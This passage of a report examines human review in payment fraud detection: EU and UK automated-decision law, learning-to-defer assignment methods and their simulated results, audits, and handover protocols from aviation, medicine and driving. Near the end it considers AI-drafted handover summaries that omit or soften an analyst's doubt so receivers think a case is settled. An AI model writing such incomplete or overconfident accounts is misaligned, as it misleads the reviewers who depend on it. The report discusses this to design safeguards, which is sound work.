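Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, provided people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. According to Chiodo and colleagues,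 the British data protection regulator's guidance requires a reviewer to weigh up and interpret the software's output before applying it. They consider this equivalent to an endpoint action.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to ensure that people can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. Organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Reviews like those in the Dutch affair, where reviewers could not find out why an application had scored high, would probably not meet these requirements.

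Most bank fraud detection falls outside these duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the Dutch model would probably count as high-risk today. MiDAS might not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI.

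The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Until December 2027, a European benefits office that sends unexplained scores to its staff must comply with the GDPR but not with Article 14 of the AI Act.

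## Rules that decide which cases a person should get

Even a reviewer with enough time, information and authority adds nothing to a case that the software would have decided equally well alone. Under a fixed review band, people get the cases where the software's confidence is lowest, whether or not they are likely to do better than the software. Researchers call this approach rejection learning, and it goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970.

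In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which means training a system to choose which cases to decide itself and which to give to a person. The system estimates whether it or the person is more likely to be right on each case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online merchant whose analysts have time to review about 5% of purchases. If the analysts would do no better than the software on some doubtful purchases, they should review others instead.

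### Finding the cheapest assignment

Suppose a bank has to divide a batch of cases between its software and several named analysts. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if case *i* goes to decision-maker *j* and 0 if it doesn't, with *j* = 0 for the software. *C*ᵢⱼ is the expected cost of the errors that *j* would make on case *i*. The bank wants to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every case *i*

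Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *H*ⱼ for every analyst *j*

The first condition gives each case exactly one decision-maker. The second limits each analyst to *H*ⱼ cases. The expected cost has a term for each kind of error:

*C*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ × *m*ᵢⱼ × *F* + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × *r*ᵢⱼ × *R*

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the case is fraudulent, *m*ᵢⱼ is the chance that *j* would approve it if it were fraudulent, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the chance that *j* would refuse it if it were legitimate. *F* is the cost of a missed fraud and *R* is the cost of a wrong refusal.

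In the invented example below, one analyst has time for two of four cases. For simplicity, both kinds of error cost the same within each case.

| Case | Software wrong | Analyst wrong | Cost of an error | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 40% | $200 | $10 |
| B | 40% | 38% | $500 | $10 |
| C | 20% | 5% | $200 | $30 |
| D | 10% | 4% | $1,000 | $60 |

Cases A and B might be transfers that a deceived customer says are legitimate, and C and D might be card orders that the cardholder can confirm or deny. If the software decided all four, the expected cost would be $430. Giving the analyst the two most uncertain cases, A and B, lowers it to $410, while giving the analyst C and D instead lowers it to $340. D is the case most worth reviewing, even though it is the one the software is most confident about.

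A bank with one analyst can rank cases by the saving, but a bank with several has to consider the whole batch. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one case, and all errors cost the same. Ana has a 5% chance of getting the first case wrong and a 10% chance of getting the second wrong. Ben's chances are 8% and 40%. If the software assigns the cases in order, Ana gets the first because she is better at it, and Ben gets the second, for a total of 0.45 expected errors. Swapping their cases reduces the total to 0.18. Leitão and colleagues similarly argue that if a team has one outstanding analyst, that analyst should take the cases the others are most likely to get wrong.

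### How DeCCaF assigns alerts

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) present DeCCaF, a five-step method for such assignments, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Most of them worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

1. A fraud model raises alerts. For a few months, the bank gives each alert to a randomly chosen analyst and records the decision.
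2. A classifier learns from these alerts to estimate the probability of fraud.
3. A second model, the human expertise model, learns to estimate the probability that a particular analyst will be right about a particular alert. It covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as one of its inputs.
4. Both models give more weight in training to examples on which an error would cost more.
5. For each new batch, a constraint solver (a program that searches for the best combination within fixed limits) assigns every alert to the classifier or an analyst. It maximises the total estimated probability of a correct decision, which the weighting has adjusted for cost.

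The third step makes DeCCaF more practical than many earlier methods because it needs only one verdict per alert. Those methods needed every analyst's verdict on every training case, and a team of nine that reviewed everything nine times would have a ninth of its normal capacity.

Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately from the rule that assigns cases. Some other methods train the two together, which lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep. Leitão and colleagues warn that such a classifier is useless on the cases it normally hands over, so if analysts are suddenly unavailable, the software has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

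### DeCCaF's results with nine synthetic analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud in applications to open bank accounts, not in payments. They used a public dataset of a million synthetic applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. The nine analysts were also synthetic. A formula set each analyst's probability of error based on the details of the application and the fraud model's score.

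The researchers varied the share of legitimate applications that raised an alert (5% or 15%) and how much a missed fraud cost compared with a wrong refusal. They ran 25 variations of each combination. The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. The one-vs-all method trains a separate model for each analyst and, when the best analyst for an alert has reached capacity, tries the next best.

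| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud, in wrong refusals | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

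DeCCaF was significantly better than both random assignment and one-vs-all in five of the six combinations, and the result in the first row of the table was inconclusive. Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4%, apparently compared with one-vs-all. The figures in the table imply a saving of about 13% compared with random assignment.

At least some of this saving came from something other than knowing which analysts decide well. When a missed fraud cost as much as 88 wrong refusals, the human expertise model was no better than chance at ranking analysts' correct decisions above their incorrect ones. DeCCaF still beat random assignment in the fourth row, and Alves and colleagues point out that a system can also gain by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

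The test also required an even split, so each analyst and the classifier received about a tenth of the alerts. A bank that pays for every review would leave many more to the classifier. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how to divide alerts among analysts than for deciding how many to give them in total.

### FiFAR: when random assignment won

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had obtained a much less encouraging result. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) built a dataset for testing such methods from the same kind of account applications, with 50 synthetic analysts. They defined 300 test scenarios by varying the batch size, the share of cases that people could review, the number of absent analysts and the kinds of analyst on the team.

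All the methods compared used the fraud score to choose which applications people reviewed, but they differed in how they assigned those applications to analysts. The first assigned them at random. The other two estimated each analyst's errors, then one assigned applications one by one and the other optimised the assignments across the whole batch. The table gives the range of losses for each method across settings, where lower is better. The fraud model alone had a loss of 918.

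| Team | Random | One by one | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of analyst | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Rely on few details | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |
| Follow the model's score | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |

With the full team, random assignment did best in every setting. The researchers think this is probably because the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts missed which kinds. The two methods that modelled the analysts reduced wrong refusals but let more frauds through. Optimising the whole batch beat random assignment only with analysts whose behaviour was easy to predict.

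Optimising the batch did make wrongful refusals of honest customers slightly more equal between the two age groups. Under random assignment with the full team, the less affected group was wrongly refused at about 30% of the other group's rate. Optimisation raised this to between 32% and 37%. The system had learned that some analysts made more mistakes about older applicants.

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues gave every group of analysts similar average accuracy. Under random assignment, though, the analysts who followed the model's score reduced the loss by only 11%, compared with 20% for the standard group. The analysts who followed the score probably made their mistakes on the same applications as the model. An analyst's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much handing cases to that analyst will help.

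The two papers differ in too many ways to show why DeCCaF succeeded where these methods failed. DeCCaF weighted its training examples by cost and had far fewer analysts to model. When 5% of legitimate applications raised alerts, each analyst had about 2,900 recorded decisions, including roughly 330 on frauds. If the same alerts were split among 50 analysts, each would have less than a fifth as many decisions.

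### Fatigue and the order of cases

DeCCaF treats an analyst's fiftieth case of the day like the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, which keeps count of the cases a person has already decided. In their simulation, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls:

accuracy = *b* + (*a* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *h*)))

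Here *n* is the number of cases decided so far, *a* is peak accuracy, *b* is the level to which accuracy eventually falls, *h* is the point halfway down and *k* sets the steepness of the fall. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 images, the person starts at 90% accuracy, peaks near 100% after five cases, and falls to 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

Sending a case to a person makes that person less reliable on later ones, so the system can't decide each case separately. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to hand over during a whole session, while keeping the total within a set limit. It might give a difficult case to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally difficult one to the software near the end of a shift.

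Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON and four existing methods on four sets of images, but not on fraud data. They scored each method by its average accuracy as the software's share of the decisions rose from none to all. FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best existing method. On one image set, its lead was 2.5 points when the simulated person's accuracy stayed high and more than 4 points under normal or rapid fatigue.

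FALCON could be expected to have some advantage, since the existing methods assume constant accuracy and the researchers designed the test around fatigue. In a further test, they used a decline measured in real mammogram readers, who detected 78% of targets at first and 66% after 100 consecutive readings. FALCON again did best, but the people were still simulated, and every case tired them equally. In fraud detection, a case that involves half an hour with a distressed customer would tire an analyst more than an ordinary one.

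### How realistic the simulated analysts are

The DeCCaF simulation looks realistic in one respect, which is that its synthetic analysts performed much like the merchant's real analysts. The simulation flagged 5% of legitimate applications and set the cost of a missed fraud at 3.5 times that of a wrong refusal, close to the merchant's ratio. Under those settings, the synthetic analysts caught 51% of frauds and refused 19% of legitimate applicants. The real analysts, working without the score, caught 49% and refused 19%.

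However, learning to defer depends more on whether people's mistakes follow a pattern that software can learn than on how often they make them. The synthetic analysts' errors follow a smooth formula with some randomness added, whereas real analysts may misjudge a case because a phone call distracted them. The FiFAR results show that the conclusion can reverse when the analysts become harder to predict.

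A bank may not have enough data to find the pattern even if there is one. In the merchant experiment, each of the three analysts saw only about 24 frauds under the first condition. A large team would collect more data over several months, but in that time fraudsters change their methods and analysts leave.

DeCCaF also does not account for deadlines. It waits for a batch of alerts before assigning them, and measures analysts' capacity in cases rather than minutes. The difficult cases it gives to the best analyst may take longest to review, and a payment can expire in the meantime. PixSim does model deadlines, but Zeimarani and colleagues simulated the analysts too.

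### Refused payments have no known outcome

The simulations include the right answer for every application, but a merchant that refuses an order usually doesn't find out whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes *r*ᵢⱼ, the chance that an analyst refuses a legitimate order, particularly hard to estimate. If the merchant recorded every refused order as fraud, an analyst who refused too many honest customers would appear to have refused none.

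Leitão and colleagues mention a partial solution that uses only approved orders. Suppose two analysts each receive 1,000 randomly chosen orders and refuse 150. Of the orders they approve, 80 of the first analyst's and 60 of the second's turn out to be fraudulent. Since both received about the same number of fraudulent orders, the second probably stopped about 20 more and refused about 20 fewer honest customers. If the second analyst had refused 250 orders, the comparison would be harder, because nobody would know how many of the extra refusals were mistakes.

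This works only if the orders are assigned at random, but learning to defer replaces random assignment. Once the software stops sending an analyst a certain kind of case, it has no new data to show whether that analyst has improved. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide data for retraining DeCCaF.

The software's own decisions need similar checks. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past data can't guarantee a low error rate today without some assumption about how fraud changes. If current outcomes are unknown and could be anything, the same records are consistent with the software being always right or always wrong. Deng therefore proposes random audits, and would let the software approve or block payments only in score ranges where recent enough audits support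 it, with people deciding the rest.

Too few audits delay automation, but audits also use up some of the time it saves, and too many cancel the benefit. In simulations on three public datasets, assuming constant error rates, Deng's method automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of decisions, but people still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of cases. In the third dataset, which concerns cryptocurrency, people decided 18.7% of cases, so audits must account for the other 24.4 percentage points, more than half of the reviewing.

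In these simulations, an audit reveals the correct label. A real auditor of a blocked payment might need to contact the customer and could still be unsure whether the payment was fraudulent. Letting through a small random sample of blocked payments would reveal more outcomes, but it would mean knowingly accepting some fraud losses.

### How analysts may respond

An analyst's error rates can change once the software starts using them to assign cases. Leitão and colleagues list changes in people's behaviour among the problems that learning to defer doesn't handle, but they did not measure the effect. An analyst who knows that the software keeps the cases it handles well may start to treat being sent a case as evidence of fraud, and refuse more honest customers.

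Assigning cases by skill can also make good analysts look bad. Suppose one analyst gets 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones right, while a colleague gets 90% and 60% right. If the software gives all the hard cases to the better analyst and all the easy ones to the colleague, the better analyst will score 80% and the colleague 90%. Alves and colleagues warn that this could be unfair to staff whose employers routinely measure their performance. The better analyst also has a reason to avoid hard cases, perhaps by escalating them. Managers could compare staff more fairly if they assigned some cases at random and judged staff on those alone.

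### The right person can still get a bad handover

An analyst's accuracy also depends on what the screen shows. In one experiment, the merchant's analysts became less accurate when they saw the model's score, and in another they became more accurate. A bank that redesigns its review screen may therefore have to reassess which analysts are good at which cases. DeCCaF can use information such as the score when it estimates an analyst's errors, but it doesn't choose what to show the analyst.

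*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the choice to include what advice the decision-maker receives. For each possible decision-maker, the system chooses the source of advice that gives the lowest expected cost, including the price of the advice, or no advice if none is worth its price. It then chooses the best combination of decision-maker and advice. Someone who would do worse than a colleague when neither has advice can become the better choice if advice helps them enough. For instance, a bank might pay for a device report only when the case goes to an analyst who makes good use of such reports.

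Advice about whether a payment is fraudulent leaves out the state of the case, so the analyst may not know that the hold expires in four minutes or that a colleague is already on the phone to the customer. The cost formula omits the harm this causes because it counts only wrong judgements. If the best analyst correctly refuses a fraudulent payment ten minutes after the software has released it, the formula records a cost of zero.

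## Handover protocols and the evidence for them

Flying, hospital care and automated driving all involve handovers of responsibility in which a misunderstanding can kill someone. Pilots have a protocol for agreeing who is flying, doctors have one for passing on what they know about a patient, and car makers have one for when a driver doesn't respond. Handovers of suspicious payments can fail in the same ways, because it may be unclear who is responsible for the payment, information about it may be lost, or the person alerted may not respond.

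### Pilots: who has the controls

A student pilot and an instructor both have working controls, so each can believe that the other is flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) attributes numerous accidents to such misunderstandings. It recommends that an instructor handing over control say "You have the flight controls", the student reply "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeat "You have the flight controls". The person giving up the controls should also look to check that the other has taken them. A student who hands them back must keep flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls".

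This last rule keeps someone flying when a message gets lost. If the instructor misses the student's offer, the student is still flying. If the student misses the instructor's reply, both fly for a moment, which is awkward but safer than neither flying. Case-management software can follow the same rule by keeping the sender's name on a case until the receiver accepts it. If the software changes the name as soon as the sender presses "escalate", someone who is at lunch may be responsible for the case for twenty minutes without knowing it.

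The FAA "strongly recommended" the exchange but did not require it. It called the procedure proven without giving accident figures or a comparison. Pilots don't always follow it well. In *You have the flight controls* (2024), published by AOPA, an American pilots' association, an examiner reports often seeing failed exchanges. One candidate's hands and feet crept back to the controls while the examiner was flying. The examiner concludes that both pilots must know who is *not* in control. On a fraud desk, that means an analyst who has escalated a case should stop phoning the customer about it.

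### Doctors: what the next person needs to know

When a hospital doctor's shift ends, a colleague takes over patients they may never have met. The main danger is that something the first doctor knew doesn't reach the second. I-PASS is a memory aid for the handover conversation. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans (what to do if the patient gets worse), and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

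Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS with trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The doctors attended a two-hour workshop and a role-playing session, senior staff observed their handovers and gave feedback, and the hospitals added the I-PASS headings to their written forms.

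Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that harmed a patient | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Near misses and harmless errors | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
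| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 (not significant) |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 (not significant) |

Medical errors fell by 23%, and errors that harmed a patient fell by 30%. There were no comparison hospitals, so something else that changed over the same period could have contributed. The last row counts against the possibility that the nurses had become less thorough, because they should then have found less harm of every kind. The hospitals also started at different times, which makes a single outside event a less likely cause.

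The reduction in errors varied widely between hospitals. At one of them, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the combined rate would have fallen by 17%, from 21.4 to 17.8. Error rates did not change significantly at three hospitals, and at two of those they rose slightly, although handovers had improved at all nine. Starmer and colleagues could not explain this. They also could not tell which parts of the programme mattered, because every hospital introduced all of them together. A bank that copied the five headings without the training and observation would be adopting something the study didn't test.

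Most later evidence is about the quality of handovers rather than harm to patients. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026), an exploratory audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found improvements in every element of the handover. The audit shows that doctors in a hospital with few resources can use the format, but not that their patients came to less harm.

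### Automated cars: what happens if the driver doesn't respond

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads but need a person to take over when they reach their limits. Regulation 157 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets rules for one kind of system, automated lane keeping, at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and exclude pedestrians and cyclists.

The version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023 requires the car to give the driver enough time for a safe transition, but doesn't set a single takeover time. If the car predicts that it won't be able to continue, it must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver does nothing. If the problem is unexpected, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

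The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. Within four seconds of the request, it must make the warning more insistent and add a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stop in the safest place it can reach. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning this manoeuvre, but may begin at once if there is a severe failure. This minimum wait is not evidence that every driver can take over in ten seconds.

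The regulation also guards against a driver who appears to have taken over but hasn't. During a takeover request, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. Even before any request, the car must keep checking that the driver is available. Once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. This prevents a kind of mode confusion in which the driver believes the car is still doing part of the driving.

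In June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new UN regulation as number 185 and reports late amendments to its fallback requirements. The timings in Regulation 157 may therefore not apply to vehicles with these systems.

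Experiments show that drivers vary widely in how long they take to take over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. In one collection of 520 takeovers from the literature, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another collection, of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly and a few take much longer, so a system designed for the average driver would give the slow ones too little time. Requesting a takeover far too early can also do harm, because drivers may treat the request as a false alarm.

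*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator experiment by the same researchers with 57 drivers. Takeovers went best when drivers had about five or six seconds left after regaining control. But every driver got the same seven-second warning, so those with five or six seconds left had reacted within one or two. They may have done better because they were more alert, not because they had more time. The effect of traffic is clearer because the researchers varied the traffic deliberately. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt more pressed for time.

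For a payment, the equivalent of the time budget is the time left in the hold window when someone escalates. It must cover the wait for a colleague to accept the case and the colleague's review. Under PixSim's assumed review times, a reviewer needs about 13 minutes to have a 90% chance of finishing. If accepting a case can take three minutes, analysts should escalate at least 16 minutes before the window closes. In Brazil's half-hour daytime window, that means escalating within 14 minutes of the bank putting the payment on hold.

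Handover in fraud detection differs from handover in cars when the person doesn't respond. Stopping is usually a reasonable choice for a car, but a bank has no equally safe choice, since paying may help a fraudster and refusing may hurt an honest customer.

### Requirements and proposals for financial crime

The legal deadlines for delaying payments and filing suspicious activity reports apply to the bank as a whole, so each bank has to work out when its analysts must escalate.

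The law can also define what an unanswered request means, so that both sides know in advance. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the law treats the bank as having consent.

Two-person approval is a common safeguard against a single person's mistake or dishonesty. The EU's AI Act will require a version of it for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people will have to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank that wants a similar rule for payments must first decide whether both people have to agree to approve a payment or to refuse one.

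The table gives the cost for 100 orders of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent, as a multiple of the value of one order. The merchant's costs and its analysts' error rates when they can see the score both come from Amarasinghe and colleagues. The calculation treats the two analysts' mistakes as independent.

| Rule | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders refused | Cost of errors | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
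| One analyst decides | 50% | 12% | 31 | 0 |
| Both must agree to approve | 75% | 23% | 27 | 82 |
| Both must agree to refuse | 25% | 1% | 35 | 18 |

At these costs, requiring two analysts to agree before approving saves money, but requiring them to agree before refusing does more harm than having one analyst. On $100 orders, the saving is about $5 per extra review, far more than the cost of a review that takes under a minute. But the saving depends on the second analyst noticing frauds that the first one missed. Skitka and colleagues' simulated flight task gives reason to doubt this, because pairs followed wrong automated advice as often as individuals did. For a transfer, the second review also uses up part of the hold window.

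A second signature makes more sense when one decision affects many payments. Crowley and Priamursky recommend that several departments jointly approve automatic closures. This applies the principle to suppression rules, where the delay matters less and a mistake is repeated.

*Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* proposes a screen that shows analysts their cases in order of priority, with the main reasons for each alert and the time left before its deadline. Analysts would record their conclusions in structured fields instead of free text, and these fields would mainly be used to correct labels, change thresholds and write new rules. A colleague who takes over an unfinished case also needs a record of what the first analyst could not settle. The article is a practitioner's design that draws on published research, and it does not report a trial.

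### A worked handover of a suspicious transfer

The following invented example combines these elements but is not a tested procedure. At 14:00 on a business day, a customer of a Brazilian bank orders a transfer of R$4,800. The software holds it for review, and the review window closes at 14:30. Clara, an analyst, phones the customer but is not satisfied. At 14:12 she sends the case to Davi, a senior analyst.

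| Element | In the example | Failure it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| State of the money | Still held at 14:12, according to the payment system | Davi "refuses" a payment that has already settled |
| Time left and default | The hold ends at 14:30, and the bank then rejects the payment | Davi starts too late, or expects a different default |
| Reason for the alert | First payment to an account that is three days old | Davi searches the file for anything that looks wrong |
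| Checks so far | Customer confirmed the order by phone at 14:09 and used her usual device | Davi repeats the same checks |
| Unresolved | She would not say how she found the seller, and someone was prompting her | Davi takes her confirmation as proof that the payment is safe |
| Next action | Call her again, ask about the seller, then approve or refuse | Each analyst expects the other to call |
| Owner | Clara, until Davi accepts | Nobody is working on the case |

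To accept, Davi has to enter the deadline and the unresolved question in his own words. This corresponds to the receiver's synthesis in I-PASS and, like the gaze check in Regulation 157, requires evidence of attention beyond a simple physical action. Once he accepts, he becomes the owner, Clara's screen confirms the change, and she leaves the customer to him. If he accepts at 14:14, he has 16 minutes left and, under PixSim's assumptions, about a 95% chance of finishing in time.

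If Davi hasn't accepted by 14:15, the software offers the case to Elisa, the duty manager, and tells Clara. If Elisa hasn't accepted by 14:17, the offer lapses and Clara must decide herself within the remaining 13 minutes, so she needs the authority to refuse the payment. If the decision didn't return to Clara, the case would wait until the timer ran out and the bank's default applied.

The software should fill in the top two rows and keep them up to date, because a typed entry of "held" can become false a minute later. The analyst in the earlier example had the same problem, believing a payment was held when it had settled. If the money has already gone, the note can keep the same headings, but the next action becomes an urgent request to the recipient's bank to block it.

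A note like this can't help with a fraud that never raises a doubt, because no handover takes place.

### Does acknowledging a case take too much time?

At PixSim's 42 alerts an hour, an extra 30 seconds per alert adds 21 minutes of analyst time every hour. That is a 7% increase on about five hours of review work, which six analysts could absorb but five could not.

However, most alerts don't need a separate acknowledgement. When software passes an alert to an analyst, opening it can count as accepting it. The full exchange is necessary only when a case passes between people. The merchant's analysts escalated between 2% and 6% of their orders, and at those rates a team with 42 alerts an hour would escalate one to three of them. Even if each handover took five minutes of staff time in total, the team would spend at most about 15 minutes on handovers for each hour of alerts.

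Handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before the I-PASS programme and 2.5 minutes afterwards, which was not a significant increase. This is encouraging for a fraud team whose analysts already talk through their escalations. A team that currently escalates with one click would be adding a conversation, so its escalations would probably take longer.

### Does the checklist become routine?

Staff may stop using a protocol, or keep using it without thinking. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (2020) describes sustaining compliance as the most evident limitation of I-PASS. It cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) notes that I-PASS has worked well for trainees, but that whether experienced doctors keep using it needs more study. The same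 question applies to fraud detection, where most analysts who receive escalations are experienced.

Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, evaluated 705 electronic handovers and found that doctors still followed the format much better 18 months after its introduction than before. Rates of readmission and of the complications they measured did not change significantly. Many things other than a handover affect whether a surgical patient returns to hospital, so this doesn't show that the improvement was useless. But together with the findings from the three hospitals where I-PASS improved handovers and errors did not fall, these results are a reason not to judge a protocol by how many boxes staff fill in.

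A fraud team could easily end up with handover notes that all say "nothing unresolved". Managers can check for this by comparing the notes with what receivers later discover. If receivers often find doubts that the sender knew about but left out, senders are filling in the field out of habit. Managers could also test for this with seeded cases that contain a known doubt. Keeping the form short helps, because each extra question that rarely matters makes people more likely to skip questions.

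### AI-written summaries

An AI agent could write most of Clara's note, which would save time and leave fewer fields empty. But a fluent summary might omit the sender's doubt, or state it so mildly that the receiver thinks the case is almost settled.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier provide only indirect evidence on this, because they tested how people or models judge alerts, not whether doubts are passed on in a handover. A handover summary could, like Singh and colleagues' assistant, give the evidence on both sides without a verdict. For example, it might list the customer's confirmation alongside the signs that someone was prompting her.

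Some results suggest that receivers would not reliably catch a bad summary. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, valid citations did not guarantee correct recommendations, and checking citations can't reveal an omission. Rajhans's novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, and the experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes extra work. An analyst at the end of a shift may well approve a draft that is slightly too confident.

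These findings support dividing the note among the payment system, an agent and the sender. The payment system can supply the state of the money and the time left. The agent can draft the reason for the alert and the list of checks, with links to the records. The sender should write the unresolved question, preferably before seeing the agent's draft, because much of what makes an analyst uneasy may never enter the records. Clara, for example, heard someone prompting the customer, which an agent reading only the account history could not have known.

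A bank could test this by preparing cases that each contain one known doubt, giving receivers either a colleague's note or an AI summary at random, and measuring how often they follow up the doubt. The bank would need about 290 handovers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the follow-up rate from 80% to 70%.
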